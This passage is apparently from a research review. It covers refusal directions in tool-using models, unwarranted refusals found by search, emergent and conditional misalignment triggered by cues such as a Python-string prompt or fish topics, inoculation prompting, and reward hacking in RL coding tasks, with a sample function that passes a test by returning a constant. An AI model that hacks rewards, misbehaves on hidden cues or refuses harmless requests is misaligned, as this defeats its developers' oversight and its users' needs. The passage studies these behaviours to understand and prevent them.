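Gemma's 90 percent is limited evidence because it covers only about 40 calls and, as described below, removing the direction severely disrupts this model. Gupta and colleagues report no patching control with a random direction, which would show how many calls disappear after any change of that size. Llama's 13 percent is hard to interpret because its average reading barely fell, so there was little to restore. Llama also made unsafe calls on 61 percent of prompts here but only 29 percent in the behavioural test, and Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference.

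The researchers also steered the models along the direction. In Mistral, a small amount of steering lowered unsafe calls from 27 to 17 percent of harmful prompts without reducing tool use on benign ones. Roughly doubling the steering nearly eliminated unsafe calls but also cut benign tool use from 51 to 5 percent. No setting in any model removed nearly all unsafe calls without a similar loss of benign tool use or a large share of broken output.

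### A weaker signal or a different one

A lower reading does not by itself mean that the model represents harm more weakly, so Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from harmful and benign requests with tools and compared it with the chat direction. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.74 in Qwen, 0.77 in Mistral and 0.80 in Gemma, but only 0.39 in Command-R and 0.21 in Llama.

The two-number example shows how to read these figures. Here are three invented ways in which tools could lower the harmful reading from 6.4 to 3.9:

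| Situation | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmful reading | Distance between averages | Cosine with chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Tools weaken the signal | (1, 1) | (2.5, 3) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Tools shift all activations | (−0.5, −1) | (2.5, 3) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Tools change the direction | (1, 1) | (7.3, −0.6) | 3.9 | 6.5 | 0.38 |

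When the cosine is high, harmful and harmless requests still differ along roughly the same direction as in chat, so a lower reading could mean that the two groups have moved closer together. Gupta and colleagues interpret the results for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma this way, as a weakened chat signal. When the cosine is low, most of the difference lies along another direction, so the reading along the chat direction can drop even if the groups are further apart than before. Command-R and Llama resemble this case, though their cosines still indicate some overlap, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine very close to zero.

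Even when the cosine is high, every activation may have shifted while the signal stayed intact, as in the third row of the table. Gupta and colleagues report the drop only for harmful requests, so their figures don't show whether the signal weakened or all activations shifted.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested for a general shift in eight models. They measured how far tools moved the activations along the harm direction, relative to the normal spread of activations along it, and did the same for 400 random directions. In every model, the movement along the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles of the random ones. Tools lower the harm reading, but they move activations about as much in directions unrelated to harm. The test included only one of Gupta and colleagues' five models, but the result makes a general shift a serious alternative explanation to suppression in the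 others.

The evidence that the direction changes is stronger. In Rodríguez and colleagues' models, the cosine between the chat and tool directions ranged from 0.22 to 0.71. Two estimates from separate requests in the same setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, the model both teams tested, the cosine between the chat and tool directions was 0.26 in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment and 0.21 in Gupta and colleagues', even though the requests and tools differed.

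Other comparisons vary with the model version and the layer. Rodríguez and colleagues found cosines of 0.25 and 0.22 between the two directions in two Gemma 4 models, compared with 0.80 in Gemma 3. In most of their models, the directions also became less similar in deeper layers, so a cosine from one layer does not describe the whole network.

### Whether the direction controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did not accept every difference between averages as a refusal direction. They computed a candidate at each layer and several token positions, and chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most, subject to three conditions:

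- Adding the direction must make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it must hardly change the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests.
- It must come from the first 80 percent of the layers, because a direction close to the output might only block particular words, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

The second condition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/q), where *p* is a token's original probability and *q* its probability after removal. The limit is 0.1. Gupta and colleagues applied this check only after choosing their layers, and report these results:

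| Model | KL at chosen layer | Layers passing the KL check | Refusal before removal | After removal | After removing a random direction | Harmless requests refused after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.59 | 4 of 21 | 78% | 94% | 78% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0 of 17 | 49% | 33% | 47% | 0% |
| Command-R-7B | 0.04 | 8 of 17 | 68% | 33% | 69% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.34 | 0 of 32 | 66% | 100% | 68% | 1% |
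| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 11 of 41 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 24% |

A KL of 1.59 means that the tokens Qwen would normally produce become about five times less likely on average (geometric mean). For Gemma the factor is above 80,000. Removing the original direction made Gemma's output unusable, so its 100 percent result comes from a modified direction.

Only Command-R passes the KL check at the chosen layer, and half of its outputs were broken after the direction was added. All five chosen layers lie at 81 to 84 percent of the depth, past the limit, whereas the directions that Arditi and colleagues selected came from 26 to 78 percent. Vectors in the residual stream usually grow longer with depth, so choosing the layer with the greatest distance between averages probably favoured late layers.

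Removing a refusal direction increased refusal in Qwen and Gemma, the opposite of the expected effect. One possible explanation is that removal sets an activation's value along the direction to zero, which would be an increase if harmful requests normally have negative values. Gupta and colleagues also tried removing a version of the direction without its component along the average activation, so that the average prompt's value was about zero. Refusal still rose, to 95 percent in Qwen and 100 percent in Gemma. Removing random directions changed refusal little, so general damage from removing a direction doesn't account for the increase either, and it remains unexplained.

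The tool calls show the same problem. In Qwen, removing the direction lowered unsafe calls from 46 to 24 percent of harmful prompts, but raising the reading by patching also prevented some unsafe calls. If the signal simply restrained action, removing it and raising it could not both reduce unsafe calls. Command-R behaved more as expected, and removing the direction raised its unsafe calls from 12 to 18 percent.

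Such failures are unsurprising for directions that have not passed the checks. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that removing candidate directions other than the selected one harmed Llama-3.1-8B and did not fully stop it from refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats even the standard interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, not as proof that refusal depends on it. Some layers in Qwen, Command-R and Llama do pass the KL check, so researchers could repeat the tool experiments at those layers.

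Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts contain a command to use a tool, which their chat prompts lack. Some of the drop in the reading may come from that command, especially since a single verb was enough to change whether Qwen3-8B called a tool on coding tasks. Fitting the direction on the same chat requests may also have slightly raised the readings for those requests, because the fitted direction partly reflects their random variation.

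### Steering the decision to fetch a page

Nawal and colleagues used random directions as controls throughout. They steered models that could fetch a web page along their text-refusal direction, at a strength chosen for each model, and subtracted the effect of a random vector of the same strength. In another experiment, they removed a requested-operation direction, which they computed as the average activation on requests with the original operation minus the average on requests with a neutral one. The table gives the change in tool calls on harmful requests, in percentage points, relative to a random direction.

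| Model | Text-refusal direction steered | Requested-operation direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | inconclusive | −2.6 (−5.6 to 0.7) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.8 | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Granite-3.1-8B | inconclusive | 8.0 (4.9 to 11.2) |
| Mistral-7B | inconclusive | −0.5 (−2.4 to 1.4) |
| Hermes-3-8B | −33.3 | 7.0 (4.6 to 9.5) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −71.4 | 9.5 (6.5 to 12.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.9 | 0.7 (−1.4 to 2.7) |

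Steering along the text-refusal direction changed tool calling in four models. The effect in Qwen2.5 had the opposite sign to that in the other three, so refusal in text and the decision to call a tool are connected, but not in the same way in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B and Granite, the random vector had apparently already pushed the call rate to its limit, and Mistral-7B called the tool too rarely for a comparison. The steering strengths were exploratory, so the large effect in Mistral-Nemo may not hold at another strength.

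Ranking Mistral-Nemo, Hermes and Llama-3.1-8B by the size of the steering effect gives the same order as ranking them by the effect of these researchers' plain-text refusal training. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect the rankings to match if text refusal and tool calling share more of their internal basis in some models than in others.

Nawal and colleagues fitted the requested-operation direction and chose its layer on one set of requests, then tested both on held-out requests. Removing the direction made calls more frequent in four of the seven models, by 2.0 to 9.5 points. When they chose and tested the direction on the same requests, calls increased in five models, by 12.8 to 50.7 points. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason for caution about Gupta and colleagues' results, because they describe no separate test set.

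The direction is not specific to harmful operations. Removing it from Mistral-7B increased calls by 4.8 points on requests whose operation was already neutral.

### Harm can still be read from the activations

Rodríguez and colleagues avoided several of these problems by keeping the original request, adding only a short instruction about how to respond, and testing each direction on requests they had not used to fit it. The direction fitted on chat prompts distinguished harmful from benign requests with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95 in chat and 0.76 to 0.91 with tools. In Llama-3.1-70B it scored 0.89 with tools, as high as the direction fitted on tool prompts, although the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.26. Two different directions can both separate the groups if requests within each group vary little along each direction, so a low cosine does not mean the chat signal has disappeared.

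These results are evidence that models still register harm when tools are present. They don't depend on interventions, so the failed removals in Qwen and Gemma don't affect them. But a probe cannot show that the model uses the information, and some of the separation may come from the vocabulary of harmful requests.

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that tools raise the level of harm at which a model refuses. They compared refusal rates with and without tools for harmful requests with similar harm readings. Refusal was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools among the third of requests with the lowest readings, and the gap was smaller among those with the highest. These results fit a higher threshold, but the comparison assumes that the same reading reflects the same degree of perceived harm in both settings. That is doubtful because tools move activations in so many directions. The differences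 in scoring and instructions described earlier also affect the refusal rates.

The same team looked for the neurons that produce the harm signal in four late layers, ranking them by how much each contributed in chat and with tools. Within one setting, rankings from separate sets of requests had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 in the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b. Between chat and tools, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45. The team then replaced the activity of the neurons most specific to one setting with its average on benign requests. In all seven models, for sets of more than 800 neurons, this lowered the harm reading in that setting more than replacing the neurons most specific to the other setting did. Attention heads showed no consistent split between the settings.

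This is causal evidence that tools change how a model computes its representation of harm. The researchers measured how switching off these neurons affects the harm reading, but did not test whether it changes what the model refuses.

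## Misbehaviour that returns when the prompt resembles the training data

Gaps in the training data could explain why refusals weaken when tools are present, but most developers do not publish that data, so outsiders cannot check. Two papers study the link between data and behaviour more directly. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched released models for unintended behaviours and, in one model with open data, traced some of them to particular training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained models on bad examples, applied common remedies, and found prompts that brought the misbehaviour back.

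### Training data in chunks

Post-training data is made up of separate datasets that differ in wording and format as well as purpose. If the requests in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training.

The search program SURF needs only a description of an unwanted behaviour and access to the model's answers. It starts from a long list of request features, such as being in Russian or allowing only a yes or no. In each round, a language model writes about 360 requests that combine up to five features each, the tested model answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring requests and weights each feature by the total score of the kept requests that contain it, so that high-scoring features become more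 common in the next round. For example, if two kept requests score 90 and 70 and both ask for a yes or no, that feature gets a weight of 160.

The searches for unwarranted refusals ended with 75 requests per model. All 75 elicited such refusals from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but only 1 percent did from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show what a determined search can find, and are little evidence of how often the models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers reworded the best requests from nine searches 20 times each and sampled 100 answers per version, the failure rates were generally still in the tens of percent.

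One failure concerns simple sums. Asked whether 5+8=13, Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues tried many wordings of a similar question, 20 times each:

| Question | Answers of "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is the statement 2+5=7 true? | 90% |
| Will 2+5=7? | 20% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
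| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The model can evidently get the sum right, so the wording must trigger the contradiction. Murray and colleagues found no clear rule for which wordings do this. They also couldn't look for the cause in the training data, because Anthropic has not released it.

### From an answer back to the data

The research institute Ai2 has made all the training data for its model Tülu 3 public. Murray and colleagues' second program, TURF, uses a language model to describe each training request and each response with ten short phrases. Given a bad answer, TURF picks the phrase that best describes what went wrong, finds the 1,000 most similar phrases describing training responses, and counts which features the corresponding requests share.

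Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a request uses elaborate vocabulary. For this failure, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from requests with formal, elaborate wording. The count does not adjust for how common such wording is elsewhere in the data, so any feature shared by most requests would also score highly. However, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset, which supports the link between elaborate wording and code.

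In another example, Tülu 3 writes Python code as if it were calling a tool, but it cannot run Python, so it invents the output. One mathematics dataset makes up 6.8 percent of its supervised training data, and 65 percent of the responses in that dataset use a Python library for algebra. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23 percent of the dataset's requests, compared with 0.07 percent of those in the other mathematics datasets. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their meaning increased the model's use of the library by 50 percent and lowered its accuracy.

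These matches are only correlations, but the researchers tested one by retraining the model. About 250 examples had taught Tülu 3 to reject false premises in questions of a fixed form, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model then also rejected the true premise that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing such examples, or adding questions of the same form with true premises, made it reject true claims less often. This is good evidence that the training data caused the error.

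Text before the request can weaken these habits. Claude models failed much less often with Anthropic's published system prompts, which describe the intended behaviour and also make the input less like a short training example. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, added text had the opposite effect because it made the input more like the bad examples.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then gave harmful advice, lied and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and 65 percent when the prompt evoked coding. Conditional misalignment is the extreme case, in which such answers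 appear only when the prompt contains cues from the bad examples.

Dubiński and colleagues measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In the coding experiments, they excluded answers that were mostly code.

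The absolute rates depend heavily on these choices. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a rate of 6 percent on a set of 48 pre-registered questions and 20 percent on the selected ones. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say that the rates are sensitive to the judge and the thresholds, and can conflate misalignment with lost ability. Comparisons between the same questions with and without a cue should suffer less from these problems, since the scoring is usually the same too.

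### Insecure code among good conversations

One proposed remedy is to mix bad data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with ordinary chat requests and helpful answers from GPT-4.1, varying the share of insecure code. They then asked the same eight questions without a system prompt and again with one that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

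| Model | Insecure code in training | No system prompt | Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested only without the system prompt would conclude that the remedy had worked, even when the training data had nine insecure examples for every good one. The Python-string prompt is not harmful in itself, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it.

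The mixed data contains no examples of good behaviour in a coding context, much as the invented training set of chat and tool requests left out one combination. A model that misbehaved only around code would therefore fit the data perfectly. This gap does not explain the emergent part, which is that the misbehaviour spreads to questions about money or marriage once the cue is present.

Cues other than a Python string also raised the rate of misbehaviour. These included a template for a web application and, to a lesser extent, a note that the user is a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when trained on either insecure code or bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

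### A subject as the cue

Code differs from conversation in both format and subject, so these results do not show which one the models learned to use. To separate them, Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset of 6,000 recipes. All had the same form, but only those for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. They trained models on mixtures with 10, 20 or 30 percent poisonous recipes, then asked them each of the eight questions in two versions, one general and one about fish or the sea.

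After training on data with 20 percent poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent of the time when choosing guests for a seafood dinner. It gave no misaligned answers to the general versions. The researchers picked these three questions as illustrations, but the fish-themed versions led to more misaligned answers on average than the general ones at every proportion of poisonous recipes tested.

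The separation was less clear in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to general questions in any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them when poisonous recipes made up only 10 percent of the mixture. Even so, a topic can evidently trigger misbehaviour just as a format can. A tool schema could therefore act as a cue through its subject matter as well as its syntax.

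### Good conversations after the insecure code

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, the rate of misaligned answers was close to zero without a system prompt, but it was 0.41 percent with the Python-string prompt, about ten times higher.

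The remaining 0.41 percent is small, about ten answers out of 2,400 before exclusions (eight questions, 100 answers each, three training runs). Nearly all came from two of the questions. The researchers call the misalignment on those two questions substantial, but the overall rate implies an average of only about 1.6 percent across them. The cue could also elicit some remaining misalignment in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

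The order of training seems to matter a lot. The 20 percent mixture contained four good examples for every insecure one, and the misbehaviour rate with the cue was still 22.3 percent. Here, the model trained on about 6,000 insecure examples and then 10,000 good ones. The ratio of good to insecure examples was lower, but the rate was less than a fiftieth of that in the mixture. The two experiments may differ in other ways, such as the total amount of training.

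*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in response length between the good and bad examples largely explained the effect. Dubiński and colleagues' insecure code and chat answers also differ in length and form, so part of the apparent repair could have a similar cause.

### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad responses in the training data and changes the prompt. The developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then removes it when the model is in use. For the insecure code, the instruction was a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant.

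The usual explanation is that when the prompt asks for bad behaviour, the bad response is already likely, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. For example, if the model gives an insecure response a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.60 after one that asks for malice, the training loss, −ln *p*, is 3.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that prompts which elicit the bad behaviour more strongly also inoculate better.

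But *Inoculation Adapters* also found that many inoculation prompts barely elicit the behaviour they describe, perhaps because the original model refuses. With such a prompt the loss is still high, and the model can lower it by learning to misbehave when the prompt is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that this can distort the results of inoculation prompting. Every training example contains the prompt and the standard test does not, so a model can appear well behaved only because the test differs from the training data. Good behaviour that the developer wants to keep can also come to depend on the prompt.

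When Dubiński and colleagues gave inoculated GPT-4.1 models other system prompts, misaligned answers returned in up to 31 percent of cases. Some of the prompts were harmless, such as one that described the model as truth-seeking. These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

The researchers also trained models on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for the 90 answers shared an unusual formatting instruction. With that formatting, models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name 31 percent of the time. Inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers restored the instruction at test time, the rate was close to 100 percent. The rate was also substantial when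 they used an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, or even one never to adopt unexpected characters.

The instruction to be funny is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also raised the rate from 31 to 69 percent in models without inoculation. Prompt effects also varied widely between runs, from 0 to 90 percent for the same instruction. When the inoculation prompt was instead about well-known people of the 20th century, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

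### Why an opposite instruction can be a cue

A person would read "never adopt an unexpected character" as forbidding what the inoculation prompt asks for. But the bad responses appeared with only one instruction during training, so the model could have learned to misbehave when an instruction asks for it, when an instruction mentions unexpected characters, or whenever there is a system prompt. All three rules fit the examples, but only the first predicts that the model will not misbehave when given the opposite instruction.

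Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested this idea by supplying the missing examples. In their data, most responses combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French with capital letters, or technical terminology with harmful financial advice. Five percent had only the wanted trait. They repeated these clean examples until they made up a quarter of the examples seen in training, and paired them with varied system prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated text and instructions against the unwanted trait. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

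The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six combinations of model and trait, and under kinds of prompt not used in training. As a control, the researchers repeated the same clean examples equally often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them. This helped less, so the varied prompts must account for part of the improvement. They were only a partial fix, since models trained only on clean examples still showed less of the trait.

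Whether another prompt acts as a cue may depend on how the model represents it. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models against several kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1 percent with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then tried many other system prompts, comparing the activation at each prompt's last token with the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They also used a separate embedding model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt.

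The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly a prompt brought the behaviour back. A value of 1 would mean that the measure orders the prompts perfectly. The second behaviour is writing in capital letters.

| Behaviour | Model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
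| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Similarity in activations predicts the cues' effects better than similarity in text in every case. This could explain why an opposite instruction also brings back the misbehaviour, if the model's activations after that instruction resemble those during training. However, Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which gave the activation measure an advantage over the text measure, and they did not alter the activations to test whether the similarity causes the behaviour.

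### Answers from the model itself

Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from responses it has generated itself. This is called on-policy training, while training on responses from elsewhere is off-policy. An inoculated model trained on-policy has already produced the responses under the inoculation prompt, so they should have a low loss and leave less to learn.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B wrote false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on either its own answers or the other model's. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", so that a model trained on its own answers would still have something to learn. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the inoculation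 prompt, or a similar framing, was present at test time.

| Model | Training data | Another model's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | False trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | False trivia, longer prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | False trivia, longer prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | False trivia, stricter filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
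| GPT-4.1 | Bad security advice requested for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

A model's own responses were never worse in these comparisons, but their benefit ranged from almost nothing to complete removal of the misbehaviour. In GPT-4.1, the model's own responses also stopped harmless and opposite prompts from acting as cues. The Qwen results depend on the filter. The stricter one made GPT-4.1's answers less typical of what Qwen would write, and the gap widened.

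A further comparison supports this explanation. The researchers collected false answers from five models and grouped them by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. In inoculated DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt was 0.2 percent after training on the most probable answers and 8.7 percent after training on the second most improbable group. DeepSeek models trained on the same answers without inoculation had rates of 17.9 to 24.9 percent under that prompt, so inoculation reduced misalignment in these cases even when the cue was present.

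Reasoning traces also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.1. The rate was 3.1 percent after training on Qwen's answers and the reasoning that preceded them, compared with 18.4 percent in the earlier experiment without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the false answer, for instance that the user asked for it.

Most of that drop has another cause, though, because the rate was already down to 6.3 percent when they left the reasoning tags empty. They suggest that the tags themselves may help. The length of the answers may also matter, since they had at least twenty words in this experiment and at most eight in the earlier one. In Qwen3-32B, training with reasoning gave 17.0 percent, no better than the 15 to 16 percent without it.

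### Separate characters or one tendency

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that their models learned "conditional personas", completely different characters that appear depending on small cues. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning strengthened a single tendency to misbehave, and that the cue raises it further. A rate near zero without the cue does not rule this out. In the following invented example, the cue always adds 5 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, and further good training subtracts 4 everywhere:

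| Stage | Log-odds without cue | Rate | Log-odds with cue | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After mixed training | −7 | 0.09% | −2 | 12% |
| After further good examples | −11 | 0.002% | −6 | 0.25% |

In 800 answers, we would expect fewer than one misaligned answer at either stage without the cue. With the cue, we would expect about 95 at the first stage and 2 at the second. The published results roughly match this pattern, so explaining them does not require a second, hidden character.

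Other findings also suggest a graded effect. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad responses under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the unwanted trait under that prompt declined roughly in proportion. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that even a random token at the end of a prompt can influence misaligned behaviour, which would be odd if only a meaningful cue could trigger it.

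*Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises steering experiments in which adding a single "persona" direction to the activations made models misaligned and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found such a direction in Qwen2.5 before instruction tuning, but steering that model along it mostly made the output incoherent, so having the direction is not enough to produce misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) distinguishes a representation, which researchers can read and manipulate, from a disposition that the model carries into contexts it was never trained on. Steering is evidence of a representation, but describing a model as having a character usually implies a disposition.

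A single tendency does not easily explain some of the details, however. With the Python-string prompt, more insecure code in the mixture led to more misaligned answers on average, but on individual questions the rate sometimes rose and then fell. This happened when GPT-4o was offered one wish. The 95 percent intervals for the peak and the later low did not overlap, and several of the mixtures had six training runs. If more bad data only strengthened one tendency, the rate should not fall. Excluding answers that were mostly code might contribute to the fall, because models trained on more insecure code may answer in code more often, which would change the set of answers that remains.

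Neither reading explains the persona experiments well. With the inoculation prompt about the 20th century, some test prompts clearly increased misaligned answers without making the model claim to be Hitler. If one character or one tendency were behind both behaviours, those prompts should have increased both. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that the pattern across questions differs between models and between training sets. The models may have learned several partly independent tendencies that a cue can strengthen to different degrees.

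Dubiński and colleagues did not examine activations, so their experiments cannot settle the question. A stronger test would be to fit a misalignment direction on answers given with the cue and then steer the model along it without the cue. If this produced the same misaligned answers to the same questions, and the cue normally increased the activations' projection onto that direction, a single tendency would be enough to explain the answers.

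## Reward hacking learned in coding tasks and tested in other settings

The models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments learned misbehaviour from fixed sets of examples, but models can also learn it by trial and error. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only test checks that the list 3, 9, 4 gives 9. This function passes:

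```python
def largest(numbers):
    return 9
```

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model use such a trick regularly. In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose eight attempts include one correct solution, one hack and six failures. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The solution and the hack both score 0.75 above it, so training strengthens them equally. On problems the model cannot solve, only hacks pass, so they are the only attempts that training can strengthen.

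A model that learns to hack rewards in coding tasks might do so only there, or might also misbehave in conversation and other tool use. Three studies from 2026 tested this and reached different conclusions.

### How the models learned to hack

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced an Anthropic experiment with open models. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on competitive programming problems, leaving out the easy ones, in software with three known loopholes. In one setting, the system prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had already been trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that mentioned them, such as invented news articles and blog posts. A third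 setting, the result of a configuration error, combined the documents with the prompt from the first setting.

Another team used only RL to train Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, mostly on software engineering tasks. No prompt or document described a loophole. The models found the hacks themselves, and the tasks required a wider variety of them.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b on some of the RL-only team's tasks, with up to 32 tool calls per task. They also trained two versions of the model that had first gone through character training, which taught them a written constitution using documents, example answers and RL. One of the constitution's five rules was never to game an evaluation. The "assigned-rules" version learned that the rules apply because the constitution assigns them, and the "value-grounded" version learned to derive them from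 loyalty to America.

| | Golechha and colleagues | RL-only study | Khursheed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b, with and without character training |
| Source of the hack | RL, with loopholes described in the prompt, documents or both | RL, no description | RL, no description of the loopholes added |
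| Hacking in coding tasks | Learned in every setting, except by gpt-oss from documents alone | Learned, and carried over to many unfamiliar tasks | Up from 3% to 38% without character training; 52% and 13% with it |
| Chat-like tests | 0 to 11.5% misaligned | About 0 to 1% | At most 0.5% egregiously misaligned |
| Agentic tests outside coding | 0 to 71% misaligned | About 0, except one test that Kimi also failed before training | Harmful actions slightly more frequent |

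The ranges for Golechha and colleagues cover only the runs whose results they list separately. In the prompt-only setting, these were the most misaligned runs.

### From one kind of task to another

Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking on problems whose tests contradict the task description, so any pass is a hack. The instructions were to stop and point out the flaw. On average, the assigned-rules model hacked 52 percent of the time and the value-grounded model 13 percent, but results varied so much between repeated training runs that this gap is not good evidence for either constitution.

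The character-trained models also hacked on the same kind of problem when tested without the tools they had used in training, so the habit did not depend on a tool schema. It carried over less to written tasks. School of Reward Hacks is a set of mostly non-coding requests that reveal an exploitable way of grading the answer. One asks for a thank-you note that will be graded by counting words like "grateful". On this set, gpt-oss-20b already hacked often before the training and did so only slightly more afterward.

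The models in the RL-only study hacked much more in software tasks than elsewhere, although they also hacked more often on the non-coding part of School of Reward Hacks. In a maze task, they rarely searched the files for the program that calculated their reward, but they exploited it when they found it. The team concluded that the models had learned a collection of tricks and only a weak general drive to seek reward.

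### Conversation and agentic tests

None of this shows whether a model that hacks also becomes malicious. Golechha and colleagues ran six tests of broader misalignment and published separate rates for four of them. Two consist of questions in chat, one using open questions from the original work on emergent misalignment and the other asking about alignment. The other two present the model with a situation in which it can act. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe their own versions of these:

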